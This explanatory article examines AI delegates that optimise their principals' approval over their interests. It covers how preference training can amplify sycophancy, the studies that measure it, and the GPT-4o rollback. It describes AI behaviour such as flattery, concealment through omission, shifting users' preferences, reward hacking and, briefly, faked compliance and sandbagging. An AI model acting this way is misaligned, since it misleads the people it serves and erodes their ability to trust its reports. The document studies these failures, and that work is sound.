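# AI delegates that optimize their principals' approval instead of their interests

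## Delegates, principals, and the difference between approval and interests

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts or decides for a person. That person is its principal, a term from law and economics. Delegates advise, shop, negotiate and, in some proposals, vote. Developers train many of the underlying systems partly on ratings from people, and a system trained that way may learn to earn good ratings instead of serving its principal well. Good service usually earns good ratings, but a principal can also be satisfied with a delegate that leaves her worse off.

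### What delegates do now

For most of the history of software, a user specified an operation and the program carried it out. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that with agents built on large language models, the user instead sets a goal and the system chooses how to reach it. In their example, a traveller asks an agent to book a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and to reschedule a dentist's appointment if there is a conflict. The agent breaks the request into steps, consults calendars and booking sites, and may make commitments on the traveller's behalf. Users assume that the agent acts in their interest and reports honestly on what it has done.

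Shopping is one example of how far delegation to AI has gone. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026) describes personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's "dots", that compare products, track prices and check out. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI opened a payment wallet for its agents to a limited group of American subscribers. The user reviews the products, the amount and the card before confirming each purchase, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Walmart has announced that customers will be able to let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Other retailers don't want to deal with these agents, and Amazon has blocked them, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports. In a survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let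 an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 31% said they were likely to.

Some of that caution is about incompetence. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* reports a Visa study of 22 models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of test runs. In more than half of those failures, the agent bought something that did not match the customer's stated requirements. A customer will usually notice such a mistake when the parcel arrives and rate the agent lower. She is much less likely to notice that the agent passed over a cheaper item of the same kind. Checking the basket before paying does not help much, because the cheaper item is not in it.

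People also delegate to AI in private life and, so far mostly in theory, in politics. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that some users of Anthropic's assistant Claude asked it for the exact wording of messages to partners and relatives, then sent them. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes theoretical work on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In this work, artificial delegates learn how participants vote and then vote for those who are absent, with results consistent with those under full turnout.

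### The proposal that everyone should have one

A more ambitious idea responds to the worry that AI systems will do most of the important work and that most people will lose their power once their labour loses its value. This is known as "gradual disempowerment" or "the intelligence curse". *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes, among other remedies, that every human should have an AI representative that is aligned to that person and competitive with the AI systems that others use. The representative would advise its principal on how to advance her interests and would also act on them itself, at her direction. People could then invest as competitively as richer actors do (an example of strategy-stealing). They could also notice when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of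 a democracy. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the concern if it came early enough, though he wrote the post in about an hour and a half and labels its contents quick guesses.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, similarly describes AI agents as "our faithful representatives", which keep aligning to our preferences and negotiate for us. On this view, people still participate in a world that AI systems largely run, because each person has a delegate acting for her. People are supposed to retain their standing, which is the power to affect outcomes on their own terms, to contest them, and to replace whoever acts for them.

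If a person takes part in markets and politics mainly through her delegate, other parties respond to what the delegate asks for, so a delegate with the wrong aims misrepresents her. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, grants for the sake of argument that each of us has a representative aligned to us personally, but doubts that this is enough, chiefly because states and corporations would have stronger ones. This objection is about relative power, but the word "aligned" raises a separate difficulty that would remain even if everyone's delegate were equally strong.

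An intent-aligned delegate tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds, but it is not obvious how a principal would recognise one. Greenblatt's companion proposal would require AI companies to let third parties retrain their models, so that many sellers could compete over how well their versions are aligned to users. This might work well, but buyers would have to judge by what they can see, and their own satisfaction is the easiest thing for them to see. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, users of AI agents trade the quality of decisions against the effort they save. This makes the problem worse, because someone who delegates to save effort is unlikely to put much effort into checking the delegate's work.

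### Approval, stated wants and interests

Approval is the rating, choice or expressed satisfaction that a principal gives in response to an act or its reported result. Often she can judge only the report, which the delegate usually writes. Her stated wants are what she tells the delegate to get or avoid. Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she recognizes it.

The gap between what people say they want and what is in their interests is an old problem in the theory of political representation, and *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies that theory to language models. One kind of representative does what the constituents would do. Another kind, the trustee, does what the trustee judges best, an approach Edmund Burke defended to the electors of Bristol in 1774. Political theorists call the first kind a "delegate", but an AI delegate could work in either way, so "instructed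 representative" is a safer name.

An approval-seeking delegate fits neither description. It chooses acts because they will raise approval, including where they do not serve its principal's interests. It may depart from her instructions if she will like the result better, and it need not hold any view about her good. (Approval-seeking in this sense is a fault. There is also a deliberate design, the approval-directed agent, which takes the act that its overseer would rate highest on consideration.)

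Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes something good for a person. On an informed-preference account, something is in a person's interest if, with her tastes unchanged, she would prefer it once she knew the relevant facts and reasoned about them without mistakes.

On an account based on endorsement, a principal's interests are what she would stand by after reflecting on what she wants and how she came to want it. A smoker may know all the risks and want a cigarette anyway, yet wish that she did not want it. The cigarette is then in her interests if they depend on informed preference, but not if they depend on endorsement.

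On objective accounts of a person's interests, some things, such as health, knowledge or friendship, are good for her even if she would never prefer or endorse them. Her attitudes may affect how much she benefits from them, but not which things are good for her.

Proposals for delegates often implicitly draw on more than one of these accounts. Greenblatt's advisers would point out when someone seems to be making a mistake by her own preferences, which fits the informed-preference account. They would also point out when she might change her preferences on further reflection, which is closer to endorsement, though she could opt out of such advice. Sharma and colleagues treat values as something each person must discover for herself, and warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering her, even if it means well. That view is hard to reconcile with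 a delegate that works from an objective list.

### How a rating becomes the target

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs. Each output receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Someone has to supply the reward, but they don't have to write down what a good output looks like, which is very useful for tasks like drafting a tactful letter.

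People cannot score every output that a system produces in training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs in their place. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit the reward model so that the preferred output tends to get the higher score. In the common version, the predicted chance that people will prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The developers then use the reward model's score as the reward when they train the assistant.

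Sharma and colleagues, who call the stand-in a preference model, describe this as a common approach. They add that developers now also use synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, but that human feedback remains central. They also note that most preference model datasets record short-term preferences. The score used in training is therefore roughly a prediction of whether people will like an output when they see it. It does not reflect whether they will be glad of it a year later, unless someone collects that information.

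*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) connects this to what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates a task to an agent whose motives differ from their own. A human agent may withhold information for private gain. According to the paper, most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, although laboratory experiments have shown models that fake compliance or underperform on purpose. The problem can also arise without a hidden agenda. Designers may give a system an imperfect or incomplete objective (reward misspecification), and the system may then exploit loopholes in it to score well in ways that defeat the designers' purpose (reward hacking). The opportunity to do this depends on how easily someone can check the result. Software can check a mathematical proof, but a negotiation is much harder to check because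 the principal would need to know what the other side would have accepted.

### The tenant and her lease

Suppose a tenant asks her delegate to renew her lease. The delegate could renew at 1,150 a month and tell her bluntly that one of her demands was unwise, and she would rate it 6 out of 10. Or it could renew at 1,250 and praise her strategy, and she would rate it 9. She never learns the landlord's lowest price, so she can't tell that 1,250 is too high. The lease that earns the higher rating costs her 100 more a month, or 1,200 a year.

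The more expensive lease scores three points higher, so if the delegate learns from her ratings, or from a reward model fitted to ratings like hers, training makes the behavior that produced that lease more likely next time. A delegate could instead get a rent of 1,150 and break the news about her demand kindly, and she might well give that a 9 too. But as long as she cannot tell a good rent from a poor one, praise with a rent of 1,250 scores about as well as tact with 1,150, and training on her ratings does not push the delegate toward the lower rent.

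The example does not depend on which account of interests is right, provided that the two leases are otherwise alike. If she saw both offers, she would take the cheaper one. On reflection, she would hardly endorse paying 1,200 a year for a compliment. An objective list would presumably include both the money and knowing about her mistake. The accounts can conflict in other cases. Suppose the flat was her mother's and the rent is more than she can safely afford. Fully informed, she may still want to stay, and on reflection she may wish she could let it go. On an objective account, the answer would depend on how much her financial security matters relative to her tie to the place. To serve her interests in that case, a delegate would need a specified account of what those interests are.

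Some indirect evidence from real use suggests that users' approval can diverge from their interests. Sharma and colleagues classified 1.5 million Claude conversations by their potential to leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or with actions that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential, of each kind, received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The people who leave ratings are not typical of all users, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the result could reflect a robust human desire to defer. The findings also give little idea of how often a delegate's principal would approve of something against their own interests.

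### Agreement, concealment and changed wants

A delegate that seeks approval can harm its principal by agreeing with her, by hiding things from her, or by changing what she wants. The tenant's delegate does the first when it praises her strategy. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. The tenant may lose more than the 1,200, since she is now likely to make the same unwise demand in her next negotiation.

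Concealment affects what she knows about the result. The landlord might have hinted that he would take 1,150, and the delegate could leave this out of its report without writing anything false. Cheong and colleagues describe a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship through omission and slanted framing, without explicit lies. A human broker who did this would breach a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act for the client. The incentive in that test was commercial, so the test is not evidence that models hide things to win approval. It does suggest that a principal who has only the delegate's report may have no way to notice what is missing.

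The delegate can also change the tenant's preferences and leave the result the same. Over several renewals it might keep telling her how much a quick and friendly settlement is worth, until she no longer cares about the last hundred a month. This is a preference shift, a change in what a principal wants caused by the delegate's conduct. She could now learn the landlord's lowest price and still rate the 1,250 lease at 9. That rating would match her stated wants. It would also match her interests on the informed-preference account, which takes her tastes as given. Any objection would have to rest on what she would endorse on reflection or on an objective standard.

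This is also the hardest of the three to observe. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things such as "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed case of a conversation distorting a user's value judgements, but they could only identify people who recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values have shifted may not notice any harm. Kulveit makes a related complaint that almost all economic approaches to gradual disempowerment ignore where human preferences come from.

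## How training on approval produces agreement

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. In preference training, which comes next, it learns to give answers that get high ratings. A short derivation gives the exact condition under which this training on approval makes the model agree with people more often than it did before.

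### From comparisons to a reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that he thinks it can. One answer tells him that he is basically right. Another tells him, correctly, that it cannot. A rater sees both answers and picks one. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.)

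The Bradley-Terry model is the usual formula linking a reward model's scores to raters' choices. If r(A) is the score of answer A, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%. Developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring answer wins, so if raters pick the agreeing answer over the correction 73 times in 100, the agreeing answer ends up scoring about 1 point higher. The scores come out the same whether raters chose an answer because it was true or because it was pleasant.

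### From a reward to a changed model

The developers then train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for leaving the base model, which here means the model as it stood when preference training began. Without the penalty, training would push the model toward whatever odd outputs the reward model happens to overrate. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(new model, base model).

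KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimization.)

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

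where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward and put the result back into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the distribution in the formula. The first term does not depend on the trained model, and the second is zero only when the trained model matches the formula exactly. Real training gets there only approximately.

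Suppose the base model agrees with the muscle user with probability 0.3 and corrects him with probability 0.7. The agreeing answer scores 1 point more, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the agreeing answer's weight by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, which raises it from 0.3 to 2.22, while the correction's weight stays at 0.7. The trained model therefore agrees with probability 2.22/2.92, or about 0.76. That probability would be 0.54 with β at 1 and 0.96 with β at 0.25. If raters had favored the correction by 1 point instead, with β at 0.5, the probability of agreement would have fallen to 0.05.

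### When agreement rises

Most requests have many possible answers, and Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the result. Mark each answer 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the probability of agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(reward / β)) / Z,

with the covariance computed over the base model's own answers. Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive. When β is large and training moves the model only slightly, the condition reduces to a covariance with the reward itself. Agreement then rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

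Under stronger optimization, average reward can be a poor guide to whether training increases agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and one in ten is so good that it scores 3. The corrections average only 0.3. Starting from 30% agreement, training with β at 2 raises agreement to 34%, but the stronger optimization at a β of 0.5 cuts it to 7%, because it shifts the model heavily toward the few excellent corrections. A few flattering answers with unusually high scores could instead increase agreement. The result also depends on how often the base model agrees before training. If it had agreed with the muscle user only 1% of the time, the reward gap in the worked example would have raised that to just 7%.

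Only raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can produce a gap in scores in favor of agreement. Agreement gets the higher average score when its average log-odds of winning these comparisons are positive, so winning a majority of them is not enough. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons but still gets the lower average score.

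Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief, or the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but a delegate rated by its own principal is in that situation. For example, the tenant still thinks her demand was wise when she rates the message telling her that it was not.

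### How often reward models favor agreement

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the correcting responses did on the rest. Results were similar across the three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Some of the gap may reflect style, since the instructions that produced agreement may also have made the tone warmer.

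They then checked whether the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They drew N answers from a model, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and repeated this with larger values of N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement, and show that the resulting model stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. In the muscle example, the penalty is 1, the same as the reward gap, and agreement returns to 0.3, so the method does not remove sycophancy the base model already had. It also needs a way to detect when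 an answer agrees with the user, and someone has to know that the user is wrong. This is easy for the muscle question, but for the lease it would take knowledge of the landlord that the tenant's ratings do not contain. Shapira and colleagues prove that the correction is optimal but do not test it, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

### Whether the agreement was there already

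Much of the literature treats preference training as the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute this. They used three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. They ran three tests on each version:

- SycEval: the tester pushes back on a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question, and counts how often the model switches to a wrong one.
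- Perez: a user describes her opinions and asks a related question, and the score is how often the model sides with her. A neutral model would score 50%.
- ELEPHANT: the requests are for personal advice or rest on questionable assumptions, and the score reflects how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

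| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
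| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

In every row, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest late increases came from a different kind of training. OLMo 3's Perez score rose from 81.8 to 93.5 in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

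Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the agreement in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each training example showed it. Fine-tuning examples showed it about as strongly as preference examples, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This evidence is weaker than the test scores, because for two of the three models, the dataset that showed the pattern most strongly consists of math word problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson", which are hard to see as flattery.

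Ratings may still contribute to agreement, despite their results. A model that already sides with users 92% of the time cannot go much higher. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data showed the agreement pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues' account would predict. Much of the fine-tuning data was also written by other language models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that a model imitating those answers picks up agreement that raters rewarded in the earlier models.

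### Deserved agreement, and the effect of a profile

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where a response endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. An automated grader judges both the user's claim and the response. It matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

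In three public datasets of human preferences, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers play the part of the user, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. Much of this preference, but not all, concerned claims that deserved agreement. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The size of the gap seems to depend a lot on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

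The second study replaced human raters with an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. They had a language model write scoring rules that either emphasized or suppressed each one. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on these rules, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rules emphasized the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. Twenty values chosen at random gave effects in both directions. Developers who swap human raters for an AI judge can therefore still end up rewarding agreement.

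The third study involved no training. The researchers gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The users were synthetic, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in practice. The result is still relevant to personal delegates, because they are supposed to know their principals.

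### Where the papers conflict

Shapira and colleagues' theorem and Yang and colleagues' measurements can both be right. The theorem gives the condition under which preference training increases agreement, and most prompts in Shapira and colleagues' own tests did not meet it. Average agreement across many prompts could therefore change very little or fall, as it did in several rows of the table.

The two papers conflict on how often sycophancy grows during preference training. Shapira and colleagues say it often does, and they found more of it in the one trained model they compared with its predecessor. Yang and colleagues found growth in fewer than half of their cases. The methods also differed, since Yang and colleagues' models learned directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. Neither group tested the large commercial systems that people's delegates are likely to come from.

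The other conflict is over the data. Shapira and colleagues place the root cause in raters' preferences, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on those preferences, and a small preference for agreement in the data can have a large effect. In HH-RLHF, when two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time, a gap of only 0.35 in the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 0.18, that gap would raise agreement from 30% to about 75%. This is not an estimate of sycophancy, because the 59% covers true and false claims together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a model could learn a general habit of agreement from cases where the user was right.

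Ratings are probably not the only source of agreement, or even the largest one in the small models that Yang and colleagues studied. A developer who stopped using ratings could still get a sycophantic delegate. But the formula applies to whatever model the developer starts with, and where ratings favor agreement, further training on them adds to the model's existing tendency to agree.

### What people perceive

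None of these three papers measured whether the people receiving the answers felt flattered. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) had already criticized earlier work for this, since none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy. They identified five ways researchers measure it, including giving the model a user persona, asking "Are you sure?" and having a second model label the responses. They pointed out that persona tests may count personalization as sycophancy. They recommended a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers have not measured perception.

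The same gap appears in company figures. Anthropic, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison in May 2026, used an automatic classifier and found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

The objection weakens claims that a model is seeking approval, because a model can change its answer when a user disagrees for other reasons, such as uncertainty about the answer. It is less effective against claims of harm, because users may not notice sycophantic answers, and a survey of users would miss those cases.

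### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released one sycophantic model partly because it had found that users liked it. The model was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and was rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

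OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users leave, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

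The formula shows how this could happen. In an invented example, agreement scores 1 point below correction on the main signal and 2 points above it on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.4, and training with β at 0.5 reduces agreement from 30% to 16%. If the main signal's weight drops to 60% and both signals stay the same, the gap becomes +0.2, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 39%.

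Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results, users seemed to like the model. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the strength of the positive results. It later described this as the wrong decision.

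By Sunday 27 April, the company recognized the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began replacing the update with an earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, added the account of the reward signals. Neither reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the episode cannot show how much of the change was due to ratings. It does show that approval failed as a check on the finished model, since the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of feedback used in training.

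OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

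## What agreement does to the people who receive it

Users in OpenAI's A/B tests seemed to like the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but the tests did not measure how its agreement affected them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measures both how much people like agreement and how it affects their judgment. It compares advice from 11 models with advice from people, then reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on how agreeable advice affects people in a quarrel.

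### How often models take the user's side

Most earlier tests of sycophancy counted how often models agreed with claims, such as that muscle can turn into fat. Cheng and colleagues instead counted how often models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model replies "You did what's right for you", the model disagrees with her claim but endorses her action, which is what she hoped to hear.

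The researchers had a language model pick out the replies that explicitly endorsed or explicitly rejected the user's action. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among those replies. They used three sets of material:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer, usually a popular one from Reddit. The models' endorsement rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%.
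- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the community's verdict was that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% on average.

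The article's main figure, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. For the advice requests, a table in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives rates of 39.1% for people and between 77.2% and 94.3% for the models, which average about 87%. The models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A rate 49 percent higher than the human one would be 58%, lower than that of any model tested.

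The number 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it mixes different kinds of comparison. The human rate on the forum posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, and the harmful statements had no human answers to compare against.

The advice requests are the best evidence of the three, but the gap between models and people there depends on excluding replies that took no explicit stance, which were 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 69% of the human ones. Explicit endorsements made up about 12% of all human replies and 11% to 40% of each model's. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, were at about the human level. The forum result is harder to interpret because any mistake on these posts favors the poster, and a model that answered at random would have sided with the poster half the time. Still, the 51% shows that these models are unreliable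 judges of a user who is in the wrong.

### Two verdicts on the same quarrel

Two of the experiments used forum disputes in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and participants imagined themselves as the poster. In one dispute, a man tells his family about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Some participants read a reply saying that he was not in the wrong and that it was natural to share joyous news. Others read that he was in the wrong and had been inconsiderate. One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

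In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They told both versions to be polite, respectful and empathic. When Cheng and colleagues had ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations, both models endorsed participants at rates similar to the agreeable version's, so that version did not exaggerate how commercial products behave.

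The table shows the estimated effect of receiving the agreeing verdict instead of the critical one. Most of the scales run from 1 to 7, and the trust scales run from 0 to 7. The figures for the imagined disputes apply to replies in a neutral tone.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
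| Willingness to apologize, make amends or change | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants who talked to the agreeing model were about 25% more convinced that they were right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

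Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgment just as much. They also did not seem to recognize that the agreeing AI was biased. In their written reflections, 7% of those who received agreement described the AI as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who received criticism. One possible reason for the change in judgment is that fewer than 10% of the agreeing AI's messages in the live chat raised the other person's perspective.

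### What the experiments leave open

Because the researchers assigned the verdicts at random, the verdicts very likely caused the differences in the table. But the experiments had no neutral condition, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from agreement raising people's conviction and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues report that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

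The finding on preferences has the same problem. In the live chat, participants preferred a model that always took their side to one that always condemned them. The experiment does not show how they would have rated an honest adviser, who would do neither.

It is also unclear how much the agreement harmed the people who received it. In the imagined disputes, the community thought the poster was wrong, so becoming more convinced of being right was probably a mistake. For the live chat, the researchers sought conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, so some participants presumably owed nobody an apology. An apology also benefits the other person first. Whether not apologizing is bad for the participant depends on things like how much she values the relationship, and the study did not follow anyone beyond the session.

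The argument that people prefer harmful advice is therefore strongest when someone was in the wrong and would want to know it. The participants were all English speakers in the United States, and norms about blame and apology may differ elsewhere.

### Harm in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations covers what people actually asked during one week in December 2025, but it has no comparison group. A language model rated each conversation from none to severe for "disempowerment potential", the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In severe cases, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user might let the assistant make moral judgments or many decisions for her.

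Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000. These averages are low partly because about 40% of Claude use was software development, where fewer than 1% of conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. A delegate that deals with its principal's family and friends would be handling the riskier kind of conversation.

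Conversations most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright fabrication. The belief at risk was most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Users also asked for moral verdicts with questions like "am I wrong", much as posters on the Reddit forum do, and seldom disputed the answers.

Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for harm to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what she understands about her illness. The doctor could harm her, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves. Signs of actual distortion were rarer than moderate or severe potential for it. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%.

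Sharma and colleagues think these estimates are probably too low, since many users will not report harm. But the classifier had only the transcript and could not check whether a belief was false. The study also cannot show that Claude caused the beliefs, because someone who already thinks she is being followed may seek confirmation.

### Ratings after users acted on the advice

In the sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received above-average ratings. Ratings were also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but they were substantially below average where users had acted against their own values or made value judgments that were not authentically theirs.

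This finding does not show that ratings fell after people followed the advice. Sharma and colleagues compared ratings from different conversations, not from the same user before and after acting, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Low ratings are also to be expected, because the classifier often relied on users' expressions of regret to identify distorted actions and value judgments.

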